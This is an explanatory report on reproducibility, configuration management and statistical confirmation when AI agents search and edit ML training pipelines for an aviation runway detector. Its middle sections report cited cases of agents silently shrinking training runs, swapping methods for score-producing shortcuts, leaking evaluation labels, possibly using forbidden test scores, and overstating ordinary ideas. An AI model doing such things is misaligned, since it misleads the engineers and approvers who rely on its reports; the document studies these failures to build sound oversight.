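Rules written specifically for AI tools are forthcoming. The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to a June 2026 presentation from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The same presentation gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324 / ARP6983.

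### Questioning the developer afterwards

A human developer can explain a decision later. If the runway detector fails in low sun, investigators can ask the engineer why she removed the brightest training images and whether she considered keeping some of them. An agent that ran a search last year has no memory of it. A team can give the same model the old log and ask it to explain an edit, but the model will generate a new explanation, which may not describe what led to the edit.

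The agent's original explanation is more useful because it dates from the time of the decision, but it can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that agents routinely described standard techniques as creative ideas. One agent repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule as a breakthrough, though such schedules have been common for years.

Engineers also forget, change employers and supply reasons after the fact, which is why developers following AMLAS write down their reasons at the time. An agent's log can be far more complete than an engineer's notebook. With a pinned model, investigators could also delete one line from the context and see whether the decision changes, which they can't do with a person. These differences are a good reason to keep detailed records and the model itself, but not to require that the agent's search be repeated exactly.

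### The number of trials

An agent might train a hundred versions of a detector in a night, compared with an engineer's ten in a week. With so many attempts, the best score is more likely to be due to luck. This is also true of conventional hyperparameter searches, which run thousands of trials. Unlike those searches, an agent edits code, so some of its attempts may break the rules.

In 10 of the 312 searches by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the program broke the rules. Five programs trained on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and five calculated features from the whole batch of flights that they were supposed to predict one by one. These ten programs had the seven highest scores in the experiment. At that rate, a team that ran ten searches would have a 28% chance of at least one violation, since 1 − (302/312)¹⁰ ≈ 0.28, and the program that broke the rules could easily have the best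 score.

These violations were visible in the delivered code, so checking it was enough to catch them. The researchers traced where each program used the evaluation labels and how it calculated its features, then read every suspicious case.

Other influences are not visible in the code. During Piga and Forgione's searches, the system logged each candidate's score on the test set to monitor progress. They told the agent not to use these scores but acknowledge that it may have done so anyway. If it did, the winning script would look the same as one found without them. Piga and Forgione note that human researchers who see test results have the same problem. An agent, however, can respond to those results many more times. To rule out this influence, an assessor needs to know what the agent was able to read.

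The argument from the human developer is therefore correct in its main point, that a company does not have to make the agent's search repeatable. It fails if "controlling the outputs" means archiving only the winning script and weights. The company also needs an independent check of the script, a count of the attempts, and a record of what the agent could see.

### An agent that changes a live run

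So far, this section has covered only cases where the agent finishes its work before the winning run starts. If the agent can intervene during the run, search and training are no longer separate. It is tempting to allow this when the agent is already monitoring the run.

Suppose the final training of the runway detector takes 20,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001. At step 12,000, the agent sees that the validation loss has stopped falling and halves the rate to 0.0005. The update rule is now

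wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ gₜ

where the learning rate ηₜ depends on a decision by the agent. The archived script still contains 0.001. An assessor who reruns it will use that value to the end and get different weights, even on perfectly deterministic hardware.

Rerunning the training script cannot recompute the agent's decision, because that decision came from a language model outside the script. A rerun can reproduce the decisions of an automatic schedule. If the script itself halves the learning rate whenever the loss has not improved for 1,000 steps, the rerun repeats the calculation and gets the same result.

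The remedy is to log the change and turn it into a fixed schedule: 0.001 up to and including step 12,000, and 0.0005 from step 12,001. The rerun then doesn't depend on the language model. The log has to record the step, because a time such as 02:14 would correspond to a different step on a faster machine. It also has to record whether the change took effect before or after that step's update.

The replay is less informative if the training is not bitwise reproducible. On a second run, the loss might keep falling until step 12,600, and the replayed schedule would then reduce the learning rate too early. Ten such reruns would test only how well this particular schedule works. To test how well the agent supervises training, the team would have to let it supervise ten new runs, and the spread in the results would include the agent's own variability.

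Agents can also rewind a run or stop it early. Suppose the loss jumps at step 15,300, and the agent returns to the checkpoint from step 15,000 and skips the next 300 batches. A rerun can leave out the abandoned steps because they did not contribute to the final weights. It needs the step at which the agent resumed, the list of skipped batches, and any part of the saved state that the agent reset, such as the optimiser's running averages. If the agent stops the run at step 18,200 because the accuracy looks good, the log should include that step too.

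### A hosted model that labels or grades

Training can also depend on a language model that doesn't write or edit the training script. Suppose the runway team has a hosted model mark the runway in each of its 40,000 images. The team may not be able to get the same labels again, even at temperature 0. But if it has saved the labels before training starts, they are an ordinary part of the data D, and a rerun reads them from the file. For DM-07, the team could reasonably treat this step like labelling by hand.

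Rerunning the training is more complicated if the hosted model grades answers during the run. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to summarise maintenance reports, and a hosted model scores each summary from 0 to 10. With 512 summaries at each of 1,000 steps, the run uses 512,000 scores. The summaries depend on the current weights, so the company can't collect the scores beforehand.

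It can save each summary with its score. If the training is bitwise reproducible, the rerun produces the same summaries and can look up every score without contacting the hosted model. The summaries take up only about one gigabyte, at 500 tokens per summary and four bytes per token.

If rounding changes a single token, the rerun produces a summary that has no stored score. The company could contact the grader again, if it still exists, and accept that the new score may differ from the one the grader would have given originally. Or the company could skip the generation and train on the saved summaries and scores. If the training corrects for the mismatch between the two engines, the company must also have saved the probabilities that the inference engine assigned to the tokens. This kind of rerun checks the training calculation but not whether the model would have written those summaries.

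Saved scores also don't help with new data. If the company adds 2,000 reports after the supplier has withdrawn the grader, it can't use that grader to score the new summaries, so it can repeat the old run but can't update the model by the old method. Archiving an open-weight grader would allow both.

### What the log needs for a rerun

All these cases have the same structure. Let zₜ be the complete state of the run at step t, as a full checkpoint would save it. Let xₜ be everything that enters from outside at that step, such as a new learning rate or a score from a hosted model. Then

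zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, xₜ)

where F is the calculation in the archived code. In an ordinary run, xₜ is empty. If it is not, a bitwise rerun needs a repeatable F and a complete log of the values x, in the order in which the run used them. It does not need the language model that produced them.

| Intervention | What to log for a rerun | What the log cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Agent edits the script before the run | Final script, settings and seed | The search that led to the script |
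| Agent changes the learning rate during the run | Step, new value, and whether it applies before or after the update | The decision the agent would make if the loss curve differed |
| Agent returns to a checkpoint | Checkpoint, state that it reset, skipped batches | The choice it would make after a different loss spike |
| Hosted model labels data before the run | Finished labels | Labels in the same style for new images |
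| Hosted model grades answers during the run | Each answer, its score and any token probabilities used in training | Scores for answers that did not occur |
| Agent or hosted model chooses which checkpoint to deliver | Step of the chosen checkpoint | The choice among different checkpoints |

The team can check whether such a log is complete by running the replay on a machine with no network connection and no agent installed. If the script tries to contact a hosted model, it will stop with an error or fall back on a default, which shows the team that it forgot to save an input. If the log omits a manual change to the learning rate, the replay will still run without an error. To find that omission, the team has to compare the settings at every step, or the final weights if the training is bitwise reproducible.

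## Configuration management when agents keep editing the pipeline

A log is useful for a rerun only if the files it refers to still exist unchanged. Configuration management, which EASA asks for under CM-01, is meant to keep them that way. Its functions, from identifying items to archiving them, rely on people having time to read each change, which they do not have when an agent edits the runway detector's training script a hundred times in a night.

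### One edit from proposal to baseline

Suppose the agent's 37th edit makes the training program brighten some images at random, to imitate low sun, and the team's current baseline is number 7. In a well-run project, the edit could reach baseline 8 as follows:

1. The agent writes a short change request with the version it starts from, the change, the reason and the result it expects.
2. It edits `train.py` and commits the new version to Git. The harness checks that no other file has changed.
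3. The harness copies the committed files to an empty directory, records their hashes and starts the training there.
4. A separate program scores the weights. Accuracy rises from 95.5% to 95.9%, so the harness keeps the edit, and edit 38 builds on it.
5. In the morning, an engineer compares the winning script with baseline 7. Of the 100 edits, 15 are still in it. She sees that edit 37 uses an image library that the agent installed at edit 31 and that the baseline's container image lacks. She approves the library, adds its exact version to the list of dependencies and rebuilds the image.
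6. The team trains the winning script again from a clean copy and tests the new weights. The person responsible for the baseline approves the result and freezes the script, data, container image, evaluator, weights and records as baseline 8.

Until step 6, edit 37 is only a candidate. The harness has accepted it as a starting point for further edits based on one score, but nobody has approved it for the product.

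### Configuration items that an agent adds

In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessada-Vial (2026) extends configuration management to systems built from agents. Prompts, tools, language models and policies become configuration items with immutable revisions, so any change creates a new revision. A release baseline lists exact revisions of these items. She compared five platforms for operating language-model applications. All five store versions of prompts, but none has a built-in immutable baseline of the whole configuration.

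For the runway detector, the agent adds at least six kinds of item.

| Item | How it can change unnoticed | What the team should store |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The supplier updates a hosted model | Exact version and dates of use, or the weights of an open model |
| Instruction file | Someone rewords it between two nights | Every version, and which edits the agent made under it |
| Memory | The agent adds to its notes or summarises them | A copy of what the agent read before each edit |
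| Tool permissions | Someone grants extra access to get past an error | The commands, folders and network addresses open to the agent |
| Installed packages | The agent installs a library, which brings in others | Exact versions and hashes of all packages |
| Generated data | The agent regenerates labels with a newer model | The files, and the program and model that produced them |

An agent's model version matters because a newer one can be worse for a given task. For example, Microsoft (2026) pinned one of its agents to Claude Sonnet 4 because later versions of Claude did not work quite as well.

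Teams can also easily lose track of which model did what. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at NVIDIA in which 13 agents, working from a shared Git record, spent nearly 12 days looking for a way to set the weights of a new language model using other models, without training it. The server identified accounts, not language models. Eight of the accounts switched between three models, and the researchers could tell which model was in use only from the logs of the program that launched the sessions. No such logs survive for the other five accounts, which made 414 contributions.

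The same experiment shows how much an instruction can matter. Partway through, the researchers added an overview of neglected ideas and told eight of the agents to read it first. The next day, 86% of those agents' descriptions mentioned the new features, up from under 1%. The researchers could not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the overview, and they had no record of the instructions the other five agents received.

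Instruction files can get worse without anyone noticing. The O'Reilly contributor had agents rewrite 15 sets of instructions for other agents. Thirteen improved, but three of those had subtle faults. In one, the agent removed a question to the user because nobody had documented why it was there. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026), an empirical study of such files, suggests that frequent or substantial changes may indicate that an agent is not behaving as intended, which is another reason to keep the files' history.

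In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent had to read its whole research log at the start of each session. When the log grew too long to use effectively, the agent began writing a summary, which it regenerated from time to time. Its later decisions could then depend on which version of the summary it had read, so a team that keeps only the latest version cannot reconstruct what the agent knew when it made each decision.

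A baseline may need to include a second training run if the model from that run generated some of the data. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes an agent that builds medical-imaging models for doctors. One doctor worried that a model for detecting collapsed lungs would instead learn to recognise the chest drains used to treat them. The images had no labels for drains, so the agent trained another network to find drains and used its predictions as labels. Nobody checked those labels by hand. As with labels from a hosted model, the saved labels are enough for a rerun, but labelling new images also requires the drain detector and its training data.

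### What Git keeps and loses in *autoresearch*

Git keeps every committed version of a script as long as some branch leads to it. In Karpathy's loop, the agent undoes a failed edit with `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back by one commit. The rejected version stays on that computer, but a clone made over the network does not include it, and by default Git's clean-up routine may delete it after about 30 days.

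The log, `results.tsv`, still has a row for the rejected edit, with the first seven characters of its identifier, but Karpathy's setup excludes the log from version control. This is practical, since resetting the branch would also undo changes to a log committed with the script, but it lets someone delete a row without leaving a trace. An assessor who copies the repository gets the successful edits but not the failed ones or the log, and so cannot tell whether the agent made 20 attempts or 700.

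Other parts of the pipeline are outside the repository too. The program stores the training data and the tokenizer in a cache folder in the user's home directory. Each run writes its output to the same `run.log`, overwriting the previous run's training curve. The seed, 42, is in the code, so it is preserved.

The medical imaging system, which adapts the same loop, gives each run its own folder and log. But when an edit scores worse, the agent resets the branch and deletes the weights. The results log again stays out of Git.

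A team can avoid most of these losses with little effort by committing every candidate, as Shin did. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an append-only branch where every attempt, even a crash, adds a commit with the script, its metrics and the list of input features. The agent can abandon an edit by adding a commit that restores the old script.

That project keeps its model files outside Git and overwrites them on each run. To recover an old model, someone checks out the old commit and runs it again, which also tests whether the result is identical byte for byte. This method can recover old models only if training is bitwise reproducible. The project's list of committed files also doesn't include a hash of the model. A team copying the scheme should add one to compare with the regenerated file. The runway team can simply keep the weights of every version.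 If the detector has 40 million four-byte weights, a hundred versions take up 16 gigabytes.

### Baselines while several agents work

Some problems arise only when changes overlap. *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) illustrates them with an imagined researcher who interrupts an agent halfway through a change to two files. The training script already uses a new split of the data, while the evaluation script still uses the old one. If some of the old test images are now in the training set, the next score will be too high. In another case, two agents rewrite `train.py`, and one overwrites the other's work. The researcher also wants to mark a finished baseline as final, so that nothing the agent does next can change its results.

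Ordinary tools prevent most of the problems that arise when several agents edit the pipeline at once. Each agent can have its own directory and branch, and the harness can refuse to start a run until the agent has committed all the files in a change together. Combining two branches still creates a training script that nobody has run. If one agent gained 0.3 points from a new learning-rate schedule and another gained 0.2 from a new data loader, the two edits together may not gain 0.5, so the combined script needs its own training run before it can become part of a baseline.

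The team can protect a settled baseline by storing it where the agents can read but not write. The approval should list full hashes as well as a name such as "baseline 8", because anyone with write access can attach the same name to a different commit.

A later edit can also make an earlier result out of date. *DAGLoop* (2026) describes a system that links each result to the version of the specification the agent tested. If the agent then revises one component, earlier results for components that depend on it remain as a record of the previous experiment. In the runway search, if edit 60 changes how the script crops the images, edit 37 tested brightening with the old crop, so the team would need a new comparison to know whether brightening still helps.

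### A linter that changed the learning rate

A linter is a program that checks source code for errors and poor style, and some linters also rewrite the code. During the overnight run that the O'Reilly contributor described, a linter on the rented machine changed `SCALAR_LR`, the learning rate for a small group of weights in the network, from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved `train.py`.

Each time the agent chose a value, committed the file and started training, the run used 0.3 instead. The agent did not notice because it compared versions in Git and never checked the file the program was about to run. Nothing crashed, and the scores looked plausible. Experiments 30 to 38 produced no improvement worth keeping, so the contributor read the logs and found the cause. By then, the fault had wasted about four hours of computing.

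Whether a rerun uses the right value depends on when the linter changed the file. If it did so after the commit, as the account suggests, Git contains 0.5 although the training used 0.3, and an assessor who reruns the commit on a clean machine will get a different model. If the linter changed the file before the commit, Git contains 0.3 and the rerun will be correct, but the agent is still wrong about which value its experiment used.

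In conventional configuration management, the contributor would open a problem report with the cause, the affected versions and the correction. The team would then mark every affected result. The agent's log has no status for affected results, only keep, discard and crash, and these runs finished normally. The team would also need to review the discarded edits, since an edit that failed at 0.3 might have succeeded at 0.5.

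Even errors the agent notices may leave little trace. The medical-imaging agent is instructed to fix a simple mistake, such as a typo, and run the program again. This is sensible for a single error but hides a recurring one. In the final stage, however, if a step fails, the agent must report the error and how many repairs it tried. The runway team could apply that rule to the whole search.

### Agents that quietly train on less

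Something other than the agent changed the experiment in the linter incident, but agents can also change experiments without telling anyone. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published experiments from 12 areas of machine learning, looking for such changes.

Their system, ABE-Ralph, first turns the published experiment into a contract, a structured file that lists the required data, network components, training settings, comparison methods and metrics. The agent then works through eight steps, from finding the data to writing the report. Three checks follow:

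- The numerical check tests whether the scores are close to the published ones and whether the new method still beats its baseline.
- The semantic check compares the code, logs and results with the logic of the original experiment.
- The structural check analyses the program to see whether the required components are there.

Only 13 of the 30 runs passed without any shortcut. The most common fault was an unfinished experiment, in 16 runs. In six runs, the agent reduced settings such as the batch size or the number of passes through the data to fit the available computing power, without mentioning it in its report. In five, it replaced an essential part of the method with something trivial. Some runs had several faults.

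In one of the worst cases, a text generator failed to compile, and the agent replaced it with a program that looked up matching strings. The program produced the expected scores without any training. In another, the agent could not download the pretrained weights, so it trained from scratch, which made the comparison with the original invalid.

The six silent reductions make up 20% of the runs, but with 30 runs the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 37%. These were also large experiments on limited hardware, which gave the agents a reason to reduce them. An agent with five minutes per run has a similar reason, so the runway team should expect silent reductions without assuming the same rate.

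Written instructions were not enough to prevent it. The researchers gave comparison agents the same requirements in their prompts, but one of them, Claude Code, still often lowered the image resolution or bypassed layers so that the program would finish. Shin saw a milder version in economic forecasting, where the agent's searches drifted towards combining its method with others although his instructions told it not to. Those instructions also encouraged more radical ideas when progress stalled, so the agent had to choose between conflicting aims.

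Version control does not reveal this kind of reduction. If the runway agent changes the script to use 8,000 training images instead of 32,000 and commits the change, a rerun will correctly use 8,000. The pipeline is reproducible, but the person who approves the model may still believe it was trained on 32,000. To catch this, the team needs a written minimum for the number of training images and a harness that counts them during training.

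Good scores are weak evidence that the agent followed the contract. When Yu, Xu and colleagues removed the numerical check, ABE-Ralph's average quality score fell by only 0.7 points from 44.2. It fell by 1.6 points without the structural check and by 5.5 without the semantic check. But the semantic check is a model's judgement, so it can wrongly pass or wrongly reject the agent's work.

The contract is also useful when a run fails. If the GPU runs out of memory, ABE-Ralph lets the agent process fewer images at a time and add up the gradients, but doesn't let it shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side. The permitted repair can still change the rounding, so the log should include the repair.

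### Locking the evaluator and the environment

Making the evaluator read-only means preventing changes with file permissions, not just telling the agent not to make them. In *autoresearch*, the rule against editing `prepare.py` is an instruction, and Karpathy suggests disabling all permissions when starting the agent so that it can work without asking. Shin describes an automatic check that can detect changes outside the code the agent is allowed to edit and count the attempt as a failure. The medical-imaging system has weaker protection because its evaluation function is in the same file as the training loop, which the agent edits, and the agent itself has to confirm at the end that it didn't change the function.

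Protecting the evaluator's file does not fully protect the score. In *autoresearch*, `train.py` prints the score and the agent reads it from the output, so an edit to `train.py` could change the reported number, perhaps by mistake, without touching `prepare.py`. *Athanor* avoids this by leaving decisions to the agent and having the surrounding system run the jobs, store the checkpoints and evaluate them. In the runway search, the training script could save only the weights, and a program that the agent cannot edit could load and score them.

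A container uses the GPU, the GPU driver and usually the data folders of the computer it runs on. The team should identify the container image by its hash, because a name such as "latest" can refer to a different image next month. Starting each run in a fresh container also exposes undeclared packages, because the next run will fail if the agent installed a library in the previous container without adding it to the dependency list.

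The list of required packages needs exact versions. The one in *autoresearch* fixes PyTorch at 2.9.1 but sets only a minimum version for most other packages, including the one that supplies the attention kernel. Someone who installs them a year later could get a newer kernel with different rounding. The installation tool, uv, can record the exact version of every package in a lock file, and that file belongs in the baseline. It does not cover anything the script downloads while running.

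The medical-imaging agent is allowed to install new packages but not to change the versions of existing ones. These rules can conflict, because a new package may require a newer version of one already installed. In aviation, upgrading the training framework needs particular care because all the learning objectives apply again under EASA's rule on changed environments.

Hashes can show whether the controlled files are still the expected ones. Before each run, the harness calculates the hash H of every controlled file fᵢ and starts the training only if

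H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every i

where hᵢ is the hash of the version in the commit or baseline. The O'Reilly contributor plans to add a file check before each experiment and estimates that it needs three lines of code.

The check has to use the committed version as its reference. If the harness took the reference from the disk after the linter had changed the file, the hashes would match despite the change. The linter could also change the file between the check and the start of training. Running from a read-only copy of the commit prevents this.

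If the linter changes a value before the commit, even a correct hash check will pass, because the commit contains the wrong value. To catch this, the script can print the settings it actually uses, and the harness can compare them with the change request. If the agent requested 0.5 and the script prints 0.3, the run should stop.

Hashing everything before every run can be slow. If the 40,000 runway images are two megabytes each, they total 80 gigabytes and take 80 seconds to read at one gigabyte per second. For five-minute runs, the team could hash the images once, make the folder read-only, and then check only the smaller files before each run.

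### Approval at baselines instead of at each edit

If a person had to approve every edit before the agent could run it, the overnight search would not work. At ten minutes per edit, a hundred edits would take more than 16 hours to review, and the agent would spend most of its time waiting. The reviewer would also spend most of that time on edits the agent would later discard.

Under change control, engineers have always been able to try things in working copies without approval, and have needed approval only to change a baseline. If the same rule applies to an agent, the reviewer of the runway detector has to consider only the 15 surviving edits instead of all 100, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes per edit.

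Waiting until the baseline has drawbacks. If edit 10 breaks the evaluator, the next 90 results are worthless by the time anyone looks. The surviving edits may also be hard to understand together. In the NVIDIA experiment, the best program was a chain of 73 files, each modifying the result of the one before, and it used ten more files for shared code. Zhang and colleagues traced the whole chain and checked its constants against the code. A reviewer with less time might approve the program because it has the best score.

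The runway team can address the first problem by running automatic checks at every edit, and the second by asking the agent to rewrite the winning chain as one clean script. If training is bitwise reproducible, the team can check the rewrite by comparing the weights it produces with those from the original chain.

Some changes still need a person's decision before they take effect. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) describes current agents in software build and release systems as having "bounded autonomy": they work within approval structures that people control. For data, Durand and colleagues want developers to record additions, corrected labels and removals as engineering change orders, the aerospace industry's formal records of design changes. A similar division for the runway detector might look like this:

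| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Training script, within the contract | The harness keeps or discards it; a person reviews the survivors before the next baseline |
| Additional package | The agent may try it; a person approves it before the next baseline |
| Training framework, original images or labels | A person approves it before use |
| Evaluator, test data, permissions or instructions | A person makes the change and starts a new search |

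Starting a new search when the evaluator or test data changes keeps the old and new scores separate. Scores remain comparable after a change to the agent's instructions or permissions, but starting a new search makes it clear which rules applied to each edit.

A team cannot keep approving every experimental edit when agents make them, but it can still approve every change to the product. An agent can produce many more candidates in a night than a team of engineers can, but the team still decides how often to create a baseline. If the team cannot review a new baseline properly each day, it can create one each week.

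### Whether agents keep better records than people

The pace of the edits might even improve the records. A person who tries 40 settings in an evening may write down only the three that worked, while a program can save all 40 with their scores. Shin compares the result to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to their methods in advance, "except that the audit trail is automatic and complete". In the NVIDIA experiment, the agents published failed attempts along with successful ones, and 60 of their 1,703 contributions were explicitly labeled as negative or null results. Later agents cited such failures when choosing what to try.

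Good records also help the agent do its work. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu and colleagues had the agent record the starting checkpoint, data, settings, evaluation method, result and next step after every iteration. When they removed the tools for logging and planning, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%, and the agent had more trouble tracking which model to evaluate and which earlier fixes to reuse. They removed both tools together, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from logging alone.

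The case for agents is strongest for records that software creates automatically, such as commits, hashes, settings and scores. It is weaker for an agent's own account of its work. In the ABE-Ralph study, some agents reduced their training settings without saying so, though reporting it would have taken almost no effort. The runway team should therefore let the harness record what ran, and treat the agent's description as a record of what it intended.

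Automatic records can have gaps as well. The searchable index in the NVIDIA experiment lacked 45 contributions that were still in Git. People or programs had removed 21 of them, and the other 24 were first attempts that the server committed to Git but failed to index. When an agent entered a placeholder score of −1, the index ranked it as the best result. The researchers cleared the value directly in the database, and no record shows when, but the original commit still contains it.

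People caused several of the gaps in that record by changing the database, not saving some of the instructions and keeping no separate log of their interventions. The runway team would need to follow the same rules as the agent. An engineer who restarts the search with a reworded instruction file has changed the configuration, so her change needs a commit, a reason and a time, as edit 37 did.

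## Improvements that disappear on a rerun

Even a complete and accurate log can contain improvements that are not real. The agent in the runway search gets one score per edit, and random variation between runs typically moves that score by about 0.3 points. Because the loop keeps any edit that sets a new best score, it selects partly for good edits and partly for lucky runs.

### One hundred edits that do nothing

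Suppose none of the agent's 100 edits has any effect. Then the baseline and every edited script have the same true mean of 95.0%, and each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

The loop will still accept some of the edits. After edit k, the log holds k + 1 scores, counting the baseline's. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so edit k sets a new best with probability 1/(k + 1). The expected number of accepted edits is the sum of these probabilities:

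1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 = H₁₀₁ − 1 ≈ 4.2

H₁₀₁ is the harmonic number, the sum of 1/n for n from 1 to 101. This figure does not depend on the amount of noise, because only the order of the scores matters.

The amount of noise determines how far the best score exceeds the script's true mean. The chance that all 101 scores lie less than x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x)¹⁰¹, where Φ(x) is the chance for one score. Under this distribution, the highest score averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.75 points. The winning script would typically score near 95.75% but average 95.0% on reruns.

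| Useless edits tried | Expected number accepted | Expected excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.97 |

Real searches often keep more edits than luck alone would produce. The O'Reilly contributor's agent kept nine of 40 edits, compared with about 3.3 expected from luck. A plot from one of Karpathy's sessions, which Garry's List reproduces, shows 15 kept improvements from 83 experiments, compared with about four from luck. So some of those gains were probably real, but the counts don't show which.

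When some edits do have an effect, the winner's lead is part skill and part luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the split when an agent tests several candidates against the same starting point. If the true effects of the candidates have standard deviation s and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

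h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 0.15 points and e is 0.3 points, h² is 0.2. The best of 100 runway edits would beat the average edit by about 0.84 points, but only 0.17 points of that gain would be real.

Noise also leads the loop to accept harmful edits and reject useful ones. An edit that lowers true accuracy by 0.2 points still beats a single baseline score 32% of the time. Now suppose the current best script has a true mean of 95.0% but a lucky recorded score of 95.4%. An edit that raises the true mean to 95.2% has only a one in four chance of beating that record, so the loop will probably discard a real improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which describes a loop that rewrites a research agent, also warns that a rewrite the loop accepts by mistake becomes the standard for later ones.

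### What a fixed seed changes

With a fixed seed and deterministic settings, the runway team can rerun the winning script and get exactly 95.75% again. This looks like confirmation, but it repeats the same lucky draw. If m(τ) is the average score of script τ over all seeds and b(τ, s) is its luck with seed s, the score is

a(τ, s) = m(τ) + b(τ, s)

If an agent tests every training script with the same seed and keeps the one with the highest score, the improvement may hold only for that seed. Each score combines the script's average performance across seeds with the effect of the chosen seed on that script. Fixing the seed makes this effect repeatable but doesn't remove it.

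In Karpathy's session, the kept improvements included changing the random seed from 42 to 137 and adding a 5% warmup, a short period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises. Neither helped when retried in a later session.

Using the same seed for every script would make comparisons fairer if the seed affected every script's score in a similar way. The variance of the difference between two scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the run noise and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two scripts that share a seed. With ρ = 0.5, the team would need half as many runs as with separate seeds, but with ρ = 0 it would need just as many. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven extra language models because some of his improvements were as small as 0.3%. He found that the initial weights mattered quite a lot, while other randomness in training had little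 effect. Two scripts that differ by a small edit and start from the same weights might therefore share some of their run noise.

An edit that changes the order of the random draws removes the advantage of using the same seed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a program in which the code that replaced a parallel calculation used the same seed but different random streams. After a review of the saved evidence, the agent noticed the difference, restored a separate seed for each problem and reran the comparison.

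A seed-specific gain can still be useful. The aircraft carries one fixed set of weights, and those weights may be better than the average set the training script produces. The team can find out by testing them on new images. But it can't claim that the edit improved the training, and it may lose the gain when it retrains for a new camera lens.

### The price of a proper comparison

To find out whether an edit works, the team has to train both scripts with several new seeds and compare the averages. With n runs per script, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At 5% significance, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So

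Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16 σ²/Δ²

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used this formula to compare whole searches. The runway team needs about 16 runs of each script to detect a gain of one standard deviation, or 0.3 points, and about 140 to detect a gain of 0.1 points.

Testing all 100 edits this way would take 1,616 runs, including one set for the baseline. At five minutes per run, that is more than five days on one GPU, compared with a little over eight hours for the original search. About 2.5 useless edits would still pass as improvements, since 100 tests at the 5% level produce five false alarms on average and half of them point downwards. Dividing the 5% among the 100 tests would limit these false alarms but require about 37 runs per script.

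### Accepted edits that researchers tested again

The largest published success is Karpathy's two-day search. VentureBeat reports that the agent's improvements, about 20 in all, together cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent found them on a 12-layer network, and Karpathy wrote in a post that Creators' AI reproduces that all of them also worked on a 24-layer one. Changes that only seemed to help by chance would not have made a larger model train 11% faster, so many of them must be real, though a few could be useless.

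In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) retested the improvements their agent found. The agent tuned networks that steer one spacecraft towards another, in one case around a forbidden zone. After each search, they measured the run-to-run noise for that problem, retrained the best configuration with new seeds, and then removed the agent's edits one at a time to see which mattered. The gains on both problems exceeded the noise by many standard deviations. The agent could change only the values of existing settings, so its edits were easier to remove individually than code changes would be.

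Smaller gains are harder to confirm. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used a team of agents to improve a small language model. It measured the noise between runs and required any gain within that noise to hold up with a second seed. Starting from a script that the team had already improved, the agents found seven more improvements, while a single agent in Karpathy's loop found none in 100 experiments. A second seed is still a weak check, because an edit with no effect will beat the baseline half the time when each is run once more.

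Public contests apply a stricter standard. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agents trying to train a small language model in fewer steps, where each record is an average over eight seeds. In a related contest for the fastest training, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, judged that all four records credited to agents were real improvements. But METR does not know how many failed attempts preceded them. Even with eight runs per attempt, the best of 100 useless attempts would average about 0.9 standard deviations better than the true mean.

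*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) retracts a claim from an earlier draft about training an agent to operate a computer. In the original single run, the agent never made the intended click in 14 trials. Five new training runs gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), which used conventional automated search instead of a language model, scored its finalists on three seeds per task. On ten new seeds, the scores of all three finalists from an evolutionary search fell by 0.096 to 0.179, as expected if the search had favored lucky scores, but the scores of all three from a random search rose. The new seeds may have been easier or harder than the old ones, so a team should rerun its baseline on the same new seeds as the winner.

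Other searches produced little improvement on outside measures. In one of the language-model searches in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), 74% of the edits accepted by iteration 200 changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. Many were tiny, such as lengthening a warmup from 200 to 220 steps, and improved the search's own score without affecting two outside measures of the model. Overall, gains hold up better than this. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents worked to improve published methods, and the results were scored on data the agents had not seen. A gain in training turned into a loss on the test in only 8% of those runs, and in 5% of runs where the agent designed a new method.

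### Confirmation reruns and staged testing

The useful check that needs the fewest runs is for the runway team to train the winning script and the baseline with 16 new seeds each after the search, adding 32 runs to the 100 already done. The averages must leave out the score that made the script win, since including it would bring back some of the luck that helped the script get selected. Removing each of the 15 surviving edits in turn to check its effect would take another 240 runs, so the team might do this only for edits that are hard to justify or maintain.

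Rerunning each new best script during the search can stop a lucky one from becoming the new standard, but it can also lead to many unnecessary reruns. If the harness replaces a lucky score with the average of the reruns, the record drops back to about 95.0%, and half of all useless edits will then beat it and need confirmation. Requiring a lead of 0.3 points over that average reduces this share to 16%, but half of the edits with a real gain of 0.3 points will also fail to trigger a rerun.

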